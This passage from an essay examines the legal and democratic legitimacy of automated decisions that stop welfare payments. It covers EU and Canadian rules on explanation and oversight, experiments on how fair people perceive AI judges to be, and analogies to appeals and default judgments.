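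The Court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data. The explanation is mainly meant to let them give their side and contest the result, so they have to be able to understand it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result may be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

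An explanation of this kind could be very useful to the housing claimant. "If the register had shown your new address, your score would have been 0.2" points her to the mistake. But "if you had lived at your address for two years, your score would have been 0.2" could be just as true, and it gives her nothing to correct. An agency that can choose between them has a reason to prefer the second. Neither explains why a score of 0.7 is enough to stop a payment, which is a question about the threshold.

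The right can also take a long time to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the credit agency owed CK a better explanation, but the EU court did not settle what that meant until February 2025. With a similar delay, the claimant would be in rent arrears long before she got an explanation. The right is also limited to solely automated decisions, so she may not be able to rely on it if a caseworker played a meaningful part.

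The EU's AI Act classifies tools that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Developers must test these systems for accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Authorities that use them must assign competent staff and tell the people affected. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Legislators have postponed the main duties for uses such as benefits to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028.

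Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers even tools that only assist officials. It sorts systems into four levels according to how seriously their decisions affect people and how easily the effects can be reversed. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Requirements for explanation and outside review also increase with the level.

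The Canadian approach suits the claimant better than rules that depend on whether a person took part, because a caseworker's signature does not reduce the harm of an eviction. But the department assesses its own system. It may describe a stopped payment as a short, easily corrected interruption, put the fraud tool at the second level, and let the tool decide alone. The tool belongs at the third level if the department counts the risk that the claimant loses her home.

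### What people accept

Safeguards might also make people more willing to accept a machine's decision. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in two experiments in which Americans read short descriptions of consumer arbitration, bail or sentencing cases and rated how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. According to Innovation Origins, there were 6,000 participants, and the average rating was 4.4 out of 7 for human judges and slightly lower for AI judges.

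A hearing raised the ratings of both human and AI judges, so participants didn't regard speaking to a machine as pointless. An AI judge that held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision could seem about as fair as a human judge who did not. This result is useful to a court that decides small claims without hearings. But it compares an AI judge that has a safeguard with a human judge who lacks it, and the court could also have its human judges adopt the safeguard.

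Chen and colleagues also examined why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of that preference than beliefs about whether the judge understood the litigant or gave her a voice. This analysis was exploratory, but if it holds up, good evidence of a tool's accuracy might do more to persuade people to accept it than a sympathetic manner.

Later experiments added a person who reviews the algorithm's recommendation. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Human review eliminated the fairness gap overall but only narrowed it among Black liberals. According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the review was thorough in some versions and brief in others. The gap disappeared even when the review was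 minimal. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) similarly found that participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but saw little difference between human judges and a combination of the two.

A survey in Kenya found that people accept AI in a more limited role, as a legal researcher for a court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* describes how Brian Flanagan and colleagues divided 2,246 people into four nationally representative groups. In one of their cases, Martin rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall to stop a violent attack, although a rule meant to protect shoppers forbids riding one there. A court then convicts or acquits him, guided by research from either a human legal researcher or "a special computer program". Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. Overall, the source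 of the research made no difference to their ratings, though there was a small bias against the program in one of the four cases. The court made the decision in every version, so the survey doesn't show whether people would accept AI judges.

None of these studies can establish that a decision-maker is entitled to its power. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* points out that people may recognise a government's authority because its leader is charismatic, which doesn't show that its actions are justifiable. In the experiments on human review, a brief look and a careful one both closed the gap in perceived fairness, although they protect a defendant very differently. Chen and colleagues use "human-washing" to describe the danger that nominal oversight will make a flawed automated process seem legitimate. An agency that relied on ratings of perceived fairness could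 choose the 72-second review because it is cheaper and the public apparently accepts it.

The participants were also judging other people's cases from descriptions a few paragraphs long. Someone who loses her own rent money might answer differently, and so might the participants if they knew how often reviewers miss mistakes.

Public opinion still matters. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite evidence that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, and Volokh accepts that public rejection of AI judges might be reason enough not to have them, even if that rejection is irrational. So public opposition can be a good reason not to adopt a tool that would otherwise qualify, but approval can't make up for a missing mandate or an unfair procedure.

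### Whether the authority comes from the appeal

Suppose Parliament passes a statute that lets the tool suspend housing benefit, subject to every safeguard. A claimant receives a letter with the evidence and doesn't answer, so the tool suspends her payment. No person has considered her case, but she can still ask for a human review and then go to a tribunal. A sceptic might argue that the suspension's authority comes only from the people who could overturn it.

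Ordinary courts suggest that a decision doesn't get its legal force from the right to appeal it. A trial judge's order binds the parties when it takes effect, and many people who lose never appeal. The law gives both the trial court and the court of appeal their power, so the order doesn't get its force from the court of appeal. By the same reasoning, the suspension gets its legal force from the statute. If the statute doesn't supply that force, an appeal can't, as Robodebt showed.

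A trial judge has listened to both sides before anyone appeals, but after an automated stop, the appeal may be the claimant's first chance to speak to somebody who can consider her argument. If Tasioulas is right that a person must take responsibility for a ruling, the tribunal is then doing the trial judge's job. If 100 of 1,000 claimants appeal, nobody has taken that responsibility for the other 900 decisions.

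Default judgments are a closer comparison. If a builder sues a customer over an unpaid bill and the customer never responds, a court can often find for the builder without fully examining the evidence. We accept this because the customer was sent the papers and could have answered them, and because she can ask the court to reopen the case if they never reached her. The agency could similarly send the claimant its evidence, keep paying her for three weeks, and stop the payments automatically only if she doesn't reply. If she does, a caseworker would decide.

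A decision to stop a payment under those rules could have authority even if no person had reviewed it, because the statute would supply the power and the claimant would have had a real chance to prevent its use. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's "tough luck" test, under which authority is legitimate when people can regard decisions against them as just bad luck. Pettit is writing about democratic control of government, but the test fits here too. A claimant who understood the letter and ignored it could see the stopped payment as bad luck, but a South African who couldn't apply because she had no phone, or couldn't show the tribunal that a database was wrong, has no reason to see her outcome that way.

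Whether the agency can treat silence as evidence of fraud depends on why people don't answer. Some know they have no case, but others are ill, can't read the letter, or are frightened of the agency. The agency could find out by picking 100 unanswered cases at random and investigating them fully. If 30 of those claimants turned out to be honest, their silence would be no better evidence of fraud than the score was, and the agency should send someone to talk to claimants who don't answer before it stops their payments.

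The comparison with default judgments doesn't support stopping payments before the claimant has had a chance to reply. She may recover the money on appeal, but she will have had no say in whether she went without it in the meantime. An agency that wants to stop payments immediately therefore needs a separate justification, such as strong evidence that the money is about to disappear, and it needs someone to check first that the evidence applies to her.
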